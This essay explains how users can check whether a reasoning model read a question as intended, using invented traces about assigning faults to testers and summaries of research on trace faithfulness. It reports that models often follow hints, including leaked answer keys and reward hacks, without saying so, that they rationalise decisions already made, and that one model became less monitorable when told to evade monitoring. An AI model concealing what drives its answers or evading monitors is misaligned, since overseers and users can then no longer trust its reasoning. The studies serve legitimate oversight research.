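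The other example is harder to follow. Eight people sit at a round table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. DeepSeek-R1 first treats the three as a block and gets the correct answer of 720. It then fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, and much later 480. By that point it has written that Rosa and Thomas "must be on either side of Pierre". The problem doesn't require this, since Pierre could sit at one end of the three. With Pierre in the middle, there are 2 ways to seat Rosa and Thomas and 5! = 120 ways to seat the others, so 240 is the right answer to a problem with an extra condition. The 480 comes from the same condition and another factor of 2. A user who read only the first part of the trace would have found no misreading.

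Sometimes a model states an assumption only after it has reached an answer. Felder and colleagues reproduce a trace about Betty, who has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. The model adds the gifts to her savings, gets $5 and checks the result in two ways. Only near the end does it consider that she might not have the gifts yet, and it decides to count them because they are promised. Without them, she would still need $50. The model's reading is surely the intended one, but the passage shows why a user should read past the first answer.

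Li and colleagues also looked for patterns associated with correct answers in traces from five open models. Going straight from a calculation back to the problem's text was associated with wrong answers (a coefficient of −0.33 in their regression), while going from the text straight to a check was associated with correct ones (+0.27). This doesn't show that rereading does harm, since a model may go back to the question because its calculation has run into trouble. A late "Wait, the problem says…" is a good place to check the trace carefully, because the model's reading of the problem may change there.

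### Four invented traces

Suppose the manager has numbered bug reports and named testers, so the intended answer is k!·S(n,k). Each of the four invented excerpts below shows the reading in a different way.

In the first invented excerpt, the model states a wrong reading openly.

> We need the number of ways to assign n faults to k testers, with each tester getting at least one. I'll assume the faults are interchangeable, since only the workload matters. Give every tester one fault and share out the other n − k. That gives C(n−1, k−1) ways.

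The manager can object at the word "interchangeable" without following the rest. This is the check at its best.

In the second invented excerpt, only the method implies the reading.

> We have n faults to distribute among k testers, with at least one each. This is a standard stars and bars problem, so the answer is C(n−1, k−1).

The formula and the misreading are the same as before, but the assumption that the faults are identical is now unstated. "Stars and bars" is a method for counting ways to share out identical objects. One draws n stars in a row and puts k−1 bars into the n−1 gaps between them, which divides the stars into the k testers' shares. Since the stars all look alike, the method cannot distinguish Ann having fault a from Ann having fault b. A manager who knows the method will see the problem immediately, but one who doesn't will probably accept the method because it is called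 "standard".

The third invented excerpt opens with a correct restatement and then drops a condition.

> The goal is to count the assignments of n distinct faults to k distinct testers in which every tester gets at least one fault. Each fault can go to any of the k testers, and the choices are independent. So there are kⁿ assignments.

For n = 4 and k = 2, this gives 16, which includes two extra assignments in which Ann or Ben gets all four faults. The restatement improves on the manager's question by specifying that the faults and the testers are distinct. Anyone who checked only the restatement would approve the answer.

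In the fourth invented excerpt, the model weighs two readings.

> Are the testers distinct? If so, the count is k!·S(n,k). If only the grouping of the faults matters, it is S(n,k). The question doesn't name the testers, so I'll go with S(n,k).

The final answer, also invented, reads: "The number of ways is S(n,k), a Stirling number of the second kind." This is correct for interchangeable testers, but it gives 7 where the manager needs 14, and the manager can't tell from it that the model chose between two readings.

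Something close to this fourth case happens often in real traces. Huang and colleagues removed a necessary piece of information from mathematical problems and examined the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus in cases where the model's answer did not ask for it. In 19% to 28% of these traces, depending on the model and the prompt, the model recognised that it needed to ask. In one, it wrote that the best approach was "to request more details" and drafted a question, but then solved the problem in its answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) also reports that most reasoning models suspected early on that a question might be unsolvable, but few held to the suspicion.

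In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that at most about the first quarter of the trace was enough to identify the missing information in the models they tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. A user checking whether the model doubted the question should therefore read past the restatement, but may not need to read thousands of tokens.

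### A procedure for reading a trace

These cases suggest doing four things in order.

1. Write down the intended conditions before opening the trace.
2. Find where the trace states each condition.
3. Find where the trace uses each condition.
4. List a small case by hand and compare it with the model's formula.

The list comes first because a user who starts with the trace may adopt its version of the problem. The list should include conditions that seemed too obvious to mention. The manager's list might say that the faults and the testers are distinct, each fault goes to exactly one tester, every tester gets at least one fault, and the order in which a tester works doesn't matter. It is easy to forget that each fault goes to exactly one tester, but the answer depends on it. If Ann and Ben could both work on the same fault, there would be 79 assignments of four faults instead of 14. If some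 faults could stay unassigned, there would be 50.

For the invented trace that ends in kⁿ, the second and third steps give the following result.

| Intended condition | Where the trace states it | Where the trace uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The faults are distinct | In the goal | In giving each fault its own choice |
| The testers are distinct | In the goal | In counting k options for each choice |
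| Each fault goes to exactly one tester | Nowhere | In making one choice per fault |
| Every tester gets at least one fault | In the goal | Nowhere |

The gap in the third row is harmless because the calculation respects the condition, even though the trace never mentions it. The gap in the last row is the error. A condition missing from the last column therefore matters more than one missing from the middle column, except that the formula satisfies some conditions without a separate step. For example, the trace needs no step for the case with fewer faults than testers, because S(n,k) is then 0.

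Finding where the trace uses a condition takes more skill than finding where it states one. A manager who doesn't know the stars and bars method can't tell whether it treats the faults as distinct, but can change the question instead of studying the method. In *CogMath*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary condition from problems to detect models that recalled solutions instead of working them out. They checked whether the models, mostly of the GPT-4 generation, still gave the original answer. The manager can similarly delete "so that every tester gets at least one" and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer is kⁿ both times, the condition had no effect on it.

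This test can show that the model ignored a condition, but not that it handled the condition correctly. If the formula changes, the model has responded to the condition but may still have handled it wrongly. The manager also can't use the test to find out whether the faults are distinct, because the question contains no statement about that to delete.

### Testing a formula on a small case

A small case tests the formula itself and requires little mathematics. For four faults and two testers, the manager can write out the seven splits (a|bcd, b|acd, c|abd, d|abc, ab|cd, ac|bd and ad|bc) and assign the two groups in each split to Ann and Ben both ways round, which gives 14 assignments. The formulas in the four invented traces give 3, 3, 16 and 7, so all four fail. A result of 3 suggests that the formula treats the faults as identical, 16 that it allows a tester to have no faults, and 7 that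 it treats the testers as interchangeable.

The case has to give a different count for each reading. With one tester, every formula in the table gives 1, and so does kⁿ, because there is only one way to give everything to one person. With two faults and two testers, the count is 2 if both are distinct, but 1 under each of the other three readings. The manager could tell from this case that something was wrong, but not what the error was. The smallest case that gives four different counts has three faults and two testers. The count is 6 if both are distinct, 2 if only the faults are identical, 3 if only the testers are interchangeable, and 1 if neither is distinct, while kⁿ gives 8.

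Even a well-chosen case does not prove the formula. Suppose a model notices its mistake and changes kⁿ to kⁿ − k, which removes the assignments in which one tester gets everything. With two testers this is correct for any number of faults, so the manager could test it on several cases and find nothing wrong. With three testers and four faults, it gives 81 − 3 = 78, but the right number is 36. One tester must take two faults, there are six ways to choose that pair, and the three resulting loads can go to the three testers in six ways. The model read the problem correctly and made a mistake in solving it, but the manager still needs to find the mistake, so at least one case with k = 3 is worth trying.

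The user has to decide what they meant before they can make the list. The manager must decide whether "Ann has a, Ben has bcd" counts as different from "Ben has a, Ann has bcd", which they may not have considered when they typed the question.

The number of solutions to a puzzle in Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) depends on such decisions. The task is to find digits A to E so that ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The person who posed it allowed A to be 0, but the blogger took A to be nonzero and let different letters stand for the same digit, which the post made clear only later. On the blogger's reading there are seven solutions. If A may be 0, there is an eighth, 09754. If the letters must all stand for different digits, the only solution is 15078, plus 09754 if A may be 0.

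ChatGPT found only some of the seven. The blogger judged that its approach was right but that it had missed a few cases, so it apparently hadn't misread the problem. A colleague's paid version found all seven by writing a program that tried every combination. Such a program is convenient when there are too many cases to write out, but it also depends on a reading of the problem. It finds 09754 only if it starts A at 0 rather than 1, so the user has to check that line of code as they would check a trace.

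Checking a counting formula against a small case is a stronger test than reading the trace. The trace is more useful for finding out why the formula failed, or when there is no small case to list, as with an estimate that holds only for large n.

### Asking the model to state its reading first

A user can ask the model for its reading instead of searching the trace for it. The manager might write: "Before you solve this, tell me what you think I'm asking, list any assumptions that my wording doesn't settle, and wait for my reply." This also works in products that hide the trace. The reply is much shorter than a trace, and the manager can correct a misreading before the model bases an answer on it.

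But asking the model to restate the problem can be as uninformative as reading the opening of a trace. "You want the number of ways to assign n faults to k testers so that each gets at least one" would be accurate but fit all four readings. It helps to ask for something the model can't produce by copying the question, such as a list of every assignment it would count for three faults and two testers. If the list has six entries, the model is treating both the faults and the testers as distinct.

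*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a more elaborate prompt for mathematics. The prompt requires the model to identify the goal and the constraints, including ones that may seem unstated, such as whether a quantity must be a whole number. At the end, the model must check its result against all the original constraints, which could catch the invented trace that ends in kⁿ. But if the problem is underdetermined, the model has to write "I DON'T KNOW", which would not show the manager what was missing.

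Still, unlike a requested restatement, the trace may include readings that the model considered and rejected, and it shows whether a condition enters the calculation. In the kⁿ example, the model restated the problem perfectly but got the answer wrong, and the same could happen with a restatement the manager requested. The model's answer may not depend on either text.

There is some evidence that asking a model about ambiguity explicitly helps. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer directly when simply given the question. Giving them retrieved background text made them even less likely to ask what the user meant. This suggests that it is worth the manager sending "could this question mean more than one thing?" as a separate message.

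Huang and colleagues gave incomplete mathematical problems to five reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. The models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases when they received only the problem, and in about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to. With that instruction, they also asked questions about complete problems, but in no more than about 8% of cases. The incomplete problems were unsolvable as given, such as finding the number of tiles for a room whose width is unknown. A model can fully answer the tester question under any of its readings, however, so it may not ask which one is intended.

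More recent results also show that warning a model is not enough. Tsvilodub and colleagues told reasoning models that a task might lack information and that they should decline to answer if it did. All of the models were still less reliable at this than people who judged whether similar questions were answerable. Versions of the same models without training in long reasoning did better. Additional training that rewarded the models for deciding early whether information was missing improved their performance by 14.7% on average, but an ordinary user can't train a model this way. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so the strongest models may behave differently.

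There is less evidence on whether restating a problem leads to more correct answers. Yoshida and colleagues' longer prompt, which told models to check the conditions they had extracted, reduced wrong answers for all three models, but only one improved by much. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) had a language model reword school problems that five small open models had got wrong, using the sentence structure of problems they had got right. This raised accuracy on one benchmark by between 4.3 and 11.7 percentage points. But the researchers tried the new wording only on questions the models had failed, so the calculated accuracy could not fall, and a second attempt at the original wording might also have recovered some of them. The researchers' procedure also produced the rewording, whereas a user would be asking the model to restate the problem for itself. None of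 these studies compares a current model's answers with and without a requested restatement, so they can't show how many misreadings such a request prevents.

*MIRA-Math* (2026) offers a way to score at least the clarifying questions. Each of its problems has a unique answer but lacks a known piece of information, which a second model has. The tested model can ask for it in its own words, and the second model either provides it or declines. Graders can then tell exactly whether the model asked the right question, but only because the problems leave out facts and avoid differences in what a user might mean.

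Huang and colleagues found that when models ask questions, they usually ask about the actual gap in the problem. *ClarEval* gives examples of less useful questions, such as "Can you provide more details?", which leave the user to guess what is missing. The manager could answer a question like "If Ann and Ben exchange all their faults, does that count as a different assignment?" without knowing any combinatorics.

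## Whether the written reading is the one behind the answer

A user may find a reading in the trace or ask the model to state one, but in either case the model may have reached its answer some other way. A trace is unfaithful when this happens. Take the manager who asks how many ways n faults can go to k testers with at least one each, and who means distinct faults and distinct testers. The trace could mislead this manager through:

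- omission, where the trace leaves out something that drove the answer. The model might choose C(n−1, k−1) because the manager's message mentioned that formula, then argue for it without referring to the message.
- mismatch, where the trace states a reading that the answer does not follow. The model might write that the testers are distinct and then answer S(n,k), which treats them as interchangeable.
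- disconnection, where the trace has no working connection to the answer. The model would have given the same formula after a different trace, or after none.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

The Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's visible reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

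*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a study in which Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two benchmarks of academic knowledge. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

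Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and always pointing to a wrong answer. If that answer was C, the model might be told that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation, that the automatic grader would mark C correct, or that someone had obtained C through unauthorised access to the answer key. The fifth hint was a tag that looked like part of the answer key, and the sixth simply moved the target answer to the top of the list. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

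DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge had a broader idea of acknowledgment and the model may have changed in the meantime. A different way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A model's disclosure rate therefore means little without details of how the researchers worded the hints and judged the traces. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are open-ended, which makes the model less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

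A model might have learned to hide its use of a leaked answer key, but it has no evident reason to hide that it took the faults to be identical. This is only partly reassuring, since models evidently leave out harmless influences too, perhaps because these add nothing to the argument for the answer. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%). Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

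A better reason not to apply the 25% directly to misreadings is that the hint experiments test whether the trace gives the cause of the answer, whereas the manager only needs to know which problem the answer solves. Suppose the manager writes "I think it's C(n−1, k−1)" and the model adopts the formula for that reason. The manager's guess may never appear in the trace. But if the trace includes a derivation of the formula, some step must treat the faults as identical, and the manager can find that step. Omissions prevent the check from working only when the reading itself is missing, as when the model names a standard method without explaining what it counts.

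The experiments give the manager a reason not to include a guess in the question. A guess resembles the professor's opinion in Young's test, which was acknowledged in the traces in only 53.9% of cases. If the model adjusts its reading of the problem to fit the guess, its answer will look right to the manager, who then has less reason to read the trace.

### Answers that the trace does not support

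Mismatch is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the trace with the answer directly. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, removed the final answer from each trace and had a language model judge which answer the remaining text supported. They did this for more than 65,000 responses from six models in six languages. In English, the trace failed to support the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the model. When the answer was wrong, the rate was 3.4% to 12.9%. Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode did best on both measures.

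These rates are low, but they come from questions about history, politics and general facts, where a trace is often a list of claims with no derivation. The judge's mistakes may also account for some of the mismatches, since on 24 cases where two human annotators agreed, it chose their answer only 62.5% of the time.

A user can do the same thing by hand. The manager covers the final answer, reads the trace, writes down the formula it leads to, and compares that formula with the answer. This would catch a mismatch if the trace ended up treating the testers as distinct but the answer was S(n,k). It wouldn't catch a misreading of the problem that appeared in both the trace and the answer, but the manager could find that misreading in the trace.

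Sometimes a model writes that its reasoning doesn't support its answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reproduces part of a trace from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a competition problem. After a long tangent, the model answered 80, which didn't follow from anything before it, and wrote that this was a guess. Someone who read only the first half of the trace might have taken the tangent for a derivation, because it looks relevant at first.

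### Whether a hard problem forces the reading into the text

A well-known reply to the worry about disconnection is that the model cannot do without the trace on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this on how transformers work, the design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers, and nothing a higher layer computes can return to a lower one during that pass. The model can only feed a late result back to the bottom by writing a token and then reading it as input. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and a calculation with enough steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through it.

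Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. Models also write out reasoning when they do not need to, and nothing guarantees that they will keep doing this.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. If the trace is replaced with filler or other text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, however the model was trained.

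In their cleanest test, which has a known ceiling, small transformers had to multiply a long sequence of elements from a group of 60, which is like following an object's orientation through a series of rotations. With their traces, the models were right every time, even for sequences of 128 elements. When He and colleagues replaced the traces with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

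The effect was also large in ordinary mathematics. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, the same change lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points. With only the first half of its AIME traces, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the answer was already written in 38% of those halves. For problems like these, the trace is clearly connected to the answer. But the models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems without the trace, and the largest model solved the most.

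None of these experiments is about how a model chooses a reading, and the argument seems to cover that choice only in part. Deciding that the faults are identical doesn't take a long chain of dependent steps, so a model may well be able to do it in one pass, before it writes anything. The calculation that follows does have to be worked out in the text.

A long calculation will usually show which reading the model used. A model that lists the ways to share six identical faults between two testers writes pairs such as (1, 5) and (2, 4), whereas one that treats the faults as distinct has to keep track of which faults go to which tester. But if the answer is a familiar formula, the model may not need a long calculation. It could probably produce C(n−1, k−1) without any trace, and people who ask for a formula often want one like this. The trace is therefore strongest as evidence of the model's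 reading on problems where the user is least able to follow it, and weakest on routine ones.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, that reasoning isn't guaranteed to be faithful or readable. He et al. point out that their theorems don't require a trace to be either. Korbak et al. think people can by default understand what current models write, because the models learn from human language and tend to use words as people do. But they add that some relevant reasoning may still take place outside the text.

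### Choices made before the trace begins

Some experiments suggest that models settle certain choices early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the decision. In some cases the probe could predict it before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations towards the opposite decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often wrote reasoning that rationalised the new decision instead of arguing against it.

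A model may or may not choose a reading in the same way. If it does, a line such as "The question doesn't name the testers, so I'll go with S(n,k)" could be a justification for a choice it had already made. The manager would still learn that the model had treated the testers as interchangeable. But the stated reason would be a poor guide to fixing the question, since adding the testers' names might not change the reading. It would be safer to write that the testers are distinct and that swapping two testers' faults gives a different assignment.

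Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that a model's answer can become predictable before its text reveals it, and that this gap is larger on easier questions. They used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at each point in the trace, and used another language model to identify when the text itself revealed an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the second model could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the two improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. On an easy question, a model may therefore be writing as if undecided, even early in the trace, after its answer has become predictable.

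In the same study, backtracking and announcements of a sudden realisation occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. The results were inconsistent on whether they mark the moment of the shift. If the model hesitates between two readings of a question in its trace, the user should probably reword the question, even if the model ends up with the right reading this time. However, the study used multiple-choice questions, and none of the options was a different interpretation of the question.

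The argument from necessity also depends on the model's design. Korbak and colleagues warned that models able to do more reasoning internally might not need to write it down. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly before producing a token. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. The theorems of He and colleagues still hold for a fixed number of loops, but extra depth lets a model do more without writing. Their small transformers could follow about 8 multiplications without a written trace when they had two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence comes largely from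 tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

### Right answers after invalid traces

To find out how often a correct answer comes with a faulty trace, researchers need problems where a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of artificial school math problems that records which quantities depend on which.

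In one of its problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The task is to find the total number of organs in a marsh, with all arithmetic modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands and 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 14. The problem also gives a number of walruses, which is irrelevant.

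A checking program tests whether the model's trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity that the question asks for. The program can catch errors that leave the numbers unchanged. If the model adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea, it may still get 21 + 18 = 16 (mod 23). A person checking only the sums would miss this kind of error, which matters most to someone checking how the model read the problem, since the model has confused what two quantities stand for.

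Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, varying only the traces in the training data. They trained some models on valid traces, some on traces from unrelated problems, and some without traces. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

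| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The row for models trained on traces from other problems shows the clearest disconnection between trace and answer. These models answered about 82% of problems within the training range correctly but never wrote a valid trace, because the quantities in their traces belonged to some other problem. Models trained without any traces did slightly better, so the borrowed traces contributed nothing. The models trained on borrowed traces solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those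 with fifteen. Always answering 0 would get about 15%. This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues, since the models could answer without a usable trace only when there was little to calculate.

The scrambled traces show that text can help a model without making sense to a person. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no trace, even though none of its traces passed the checker. But calling these traces "invalid" is harsh, because their later sentences are well formed and the model may have relied mostly on those.

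The model trained only on valid traces is the most relevant to the manager. At 15 operations, just 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, more than in any of its training problems, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). About half of these 750 traces had visible faults, and most of those could not be parsed. The other 384 passed every test of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 377 of them, a step used the wrong quantities. Luck may explain some of the correct answers, because arithmetic modulo 23 allows only 23 results and 0 is especially common.

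In another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain. When they kept the text of a 20-operation problem but asked about a different quantity, the model still usually got the answer right. However, the share of correct answers with unnecessary calculations in the trace rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity that the original question had asked for. An unnecessary calculation in a trace can therefore be a habit from training, and doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the goal.

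These models are tiny and were trained only on artificial problems, and commercial developers have no reason to train on traces from the wrong problems. The result for borrowed traces shows that a model can produce a tidy trace and a correct answer that are unconnected, but it doesn't show that this happens in Claude or DeepSeek. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to the most capable systems is not justified. They also did not measure faithfulness. A model might compute correctly internally and write down something else.

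The decline in the model trained on valid traces is harder to dismiss, because its training data contained no faulty traces and its training gave it no reason to conceal anything. Commercial training is less strict about traces. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewards correct answers and the right format, regardless of the reasoning's content. But commercial models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may keep their traces closer to what people would write. Until someone tests those models in the same way, it seems wise to trust a trace less on an unfamiliar problem than on a standard exercise, even when the answer is correct.

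### Testing a trace by changing a number

A checking program like the one for iGSM needs the structure of the problem, which doesn't come with a user's own question. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) describes a test that needs no reference answer. The test treats the trace as a small program, changes one number in the question, runs the program with the new number to predict the answer, and asks the model the changed question. A match between the model's answer and the prediction supports the idea that the trace describes what the model does.

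In Hegde's example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the resulting 41 to get $82. The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense. At a price of $5, the same steps would give $205. When Hegde's system gave the model the question with the new price, the model answered $450. The test rejected the trace because the two answers didn't match.

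The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved only 27.8% of the 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. The test applied to 937 of the 1,319 questions, and Hegde analysed the 847 for which the program could also read the first response.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test supported the trace | 146 | 95 |
| Test rejected the trace | 122 | 484 |

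When the test supported a trace, the answer was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% across all 847 traces. A rejection was less informative, because the test also rejected 45.5% of the traces with correct answers. The model was so unreliable that it often got the changed question wrong after solving the original.

The test rejected 157 (85%) of the 185 wrong answers that Hegde's rules classed as correct solutions to a misread question. A separate detector, which looked for internal signs of error such as false equations, flagged only 28% of these misreadings, because the arithmetic in such traces is sound.

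The 28 misreadings that passed point to the test's main weakness, which is that the model's answer will match the prediction if it misreads the changed question in the same way as the original. This was uncommon with Llama-2, whose mistakes were erratic. Hegde warns that the test would catch fewer misreadings in a model with more systematic errors. A current model will make fewer random slips, so a rejection should be stronger evidence, but it may also repeat a misreading more consistently, so support could be weaker evidence that the reading is right.

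The test is poor at showing that a reading is the intended one, but this matters less for the manager, who can judge that by comparing the reading with a list of conditions. The manager can't see whether the model really uses the reading in the trace, and the test addresses that question.

Suppose the manager asks about four faults and two testers, and the trace uses stars and bars to get C(4−1, 2−1) = 3. The manager can test it by hand.

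1. Turn the trace into a recipe, with names in place of the numbers from the question. Here it is C(faults − 1, testers − 1).
2. Change one number. With six faults instead of four, the recipe gives C(5, 1) = 5.
3. Ask the question with the new number in a new conversation, without changing anything else.
4. Compare the new answer with the prediction.

If the answer isn't 5, its value may show what the model did instead.

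| Answer for six faults | Reading it suggests |
|---|---|
| 5 | Identical faults, distinct testers, as in the trace |
| 62 | Distinct faults, distinct testers |
| 31 | Distinct faults, interchangeable testers |
| 3 | Identical faults, interchangeable testers |
| 64 | Distinct faults and testers, with empty shares allowed |

An answer of 5 would confirm both that the trace describes the model's method and that the model has misread the manager, who wanted 62. An answer of 62 would be harder to interpret, because the first trace may have been unfaithful or the model may have read the same ambiguous words differently the second time. The manager could ask once or twice more, but either way the remedy is to state in the question that the faults and testers are distinct.

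Hegde's conditions for a useful change also apply when someone changes the question by hand. The trace must use the original number in its calculation, and that number should appear only once in the question, so that it is clear what to replace. The new value should not equal another number in the question, and the changed question must still make sense. The change must also alter the predicted answer. It helps if the possible readings give different answers, as they do for six faults and two testers.

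Deleting a condition and asking again, as described earlier, shows whether the condition affects the answer at all, while changing a number shows whether the whole recipe predicts the model's new answer. When the model has given a general formula in n and k, the manager can use the formula as the recipe and ask about a case with numbers. The test doesn't apply to proofs or to questions with no numbers to change.

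### What a trace summary may lose

A user who sees only a summary of the trace can rely on it only if the trace reflects what determined the answer and the summary preserves the relevant part of the trace. The faithfulness experiments discussed so far examine the first condition, mostly in models whose full traces the researchers could read.

The closest evidence on the second comes from Young, who searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such words, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The keyword search is crude, since a model can mention a professor without admitting that it followed the professor's advice. A final answer is also not a summary, and the model may leave out the hint because the user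 didn't ask about it. Still, the results show that the text a user normally reads can omit much of what is in the trace.

A summary can be accurate and still lose the reading. Suppose a trace contains this invented passage:

> I'll treat the faults as interchangeable, since only the workload matters. Each tester needs at least one, so this is stars and bars with n − 1 gaps and k − 1 bars.

An invented summary might read:

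> I counted the ways to distribute the faults so that every tester receives at least one, using a standard combinatorial method.

Everything in the summary is true, but it fits all four readings of the question. It omits the assumption about the faults and the name of the method, from which a knowledgeable manager could have inferred that assumption. A summariser could also hide a mismatch by describing a coherent route to the final answer where the trace had none.

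Korbak and colleagues point out that showing users the full trace may also pressure developers to train traces to look safe and avoid legal or reputational trouble. Such training could make the traces a worse guide to how the model reaches its answers. For this reason, the paper makes no recommendation on whether developers should show traces to users.

If a summary is too vague to turn into a recipe, the manager can still test the formula in the final answer by changing a number. The formula C(n−1, k−1) gives 5 for six faults and two testers. If the model answers 5 when the manager asks about that case in a new conversation, this shows that it treats the faults as identical, a detail missing from the summary.

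## Whether people notice a misreading

Even when the model states its interpretation in the trace and keeps to it, the user has to notice that the interpretation is wrong. A manager who means the faults to be distinct may well miss the one line in a trace of several thousand words where the model treats them as interchangeable.

Two rates describe how well a reader notices that a model has misread a problem. The hit rate is the share of misread problems in which the reader reports a misreading. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly read problems in which the reader reports one. Neither rate means much alone, since a reader who reports a misreading every time has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

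The closest studies measured how well people notice errors in general, so their figures are only proxies for the rates at which people notice misreadings.

### Planted errors in short solutions

The most detailed figures come from Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 answer 140 school mathematics, logic and factual questions in six formats, and kept the 27 that it got right in all six. They then planted errors in solutions to nine of these, one per solution. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a wrong premise, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. A wrong premise is close to a misreading. For example, if the manager had written that the testers are distinct, "the testers are interchangeable" would be a wrong premise.

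Fifty people recruited in university classes each judged one problem in all six formats. Some of the six solutions contained a planted error and the others were correct. Participants could pick out a faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell. The study counted "couldn't tell" as reporting an error.

| Format | Planted errors noticed | Right step, when they picked one | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
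|---|---|---|---|---|
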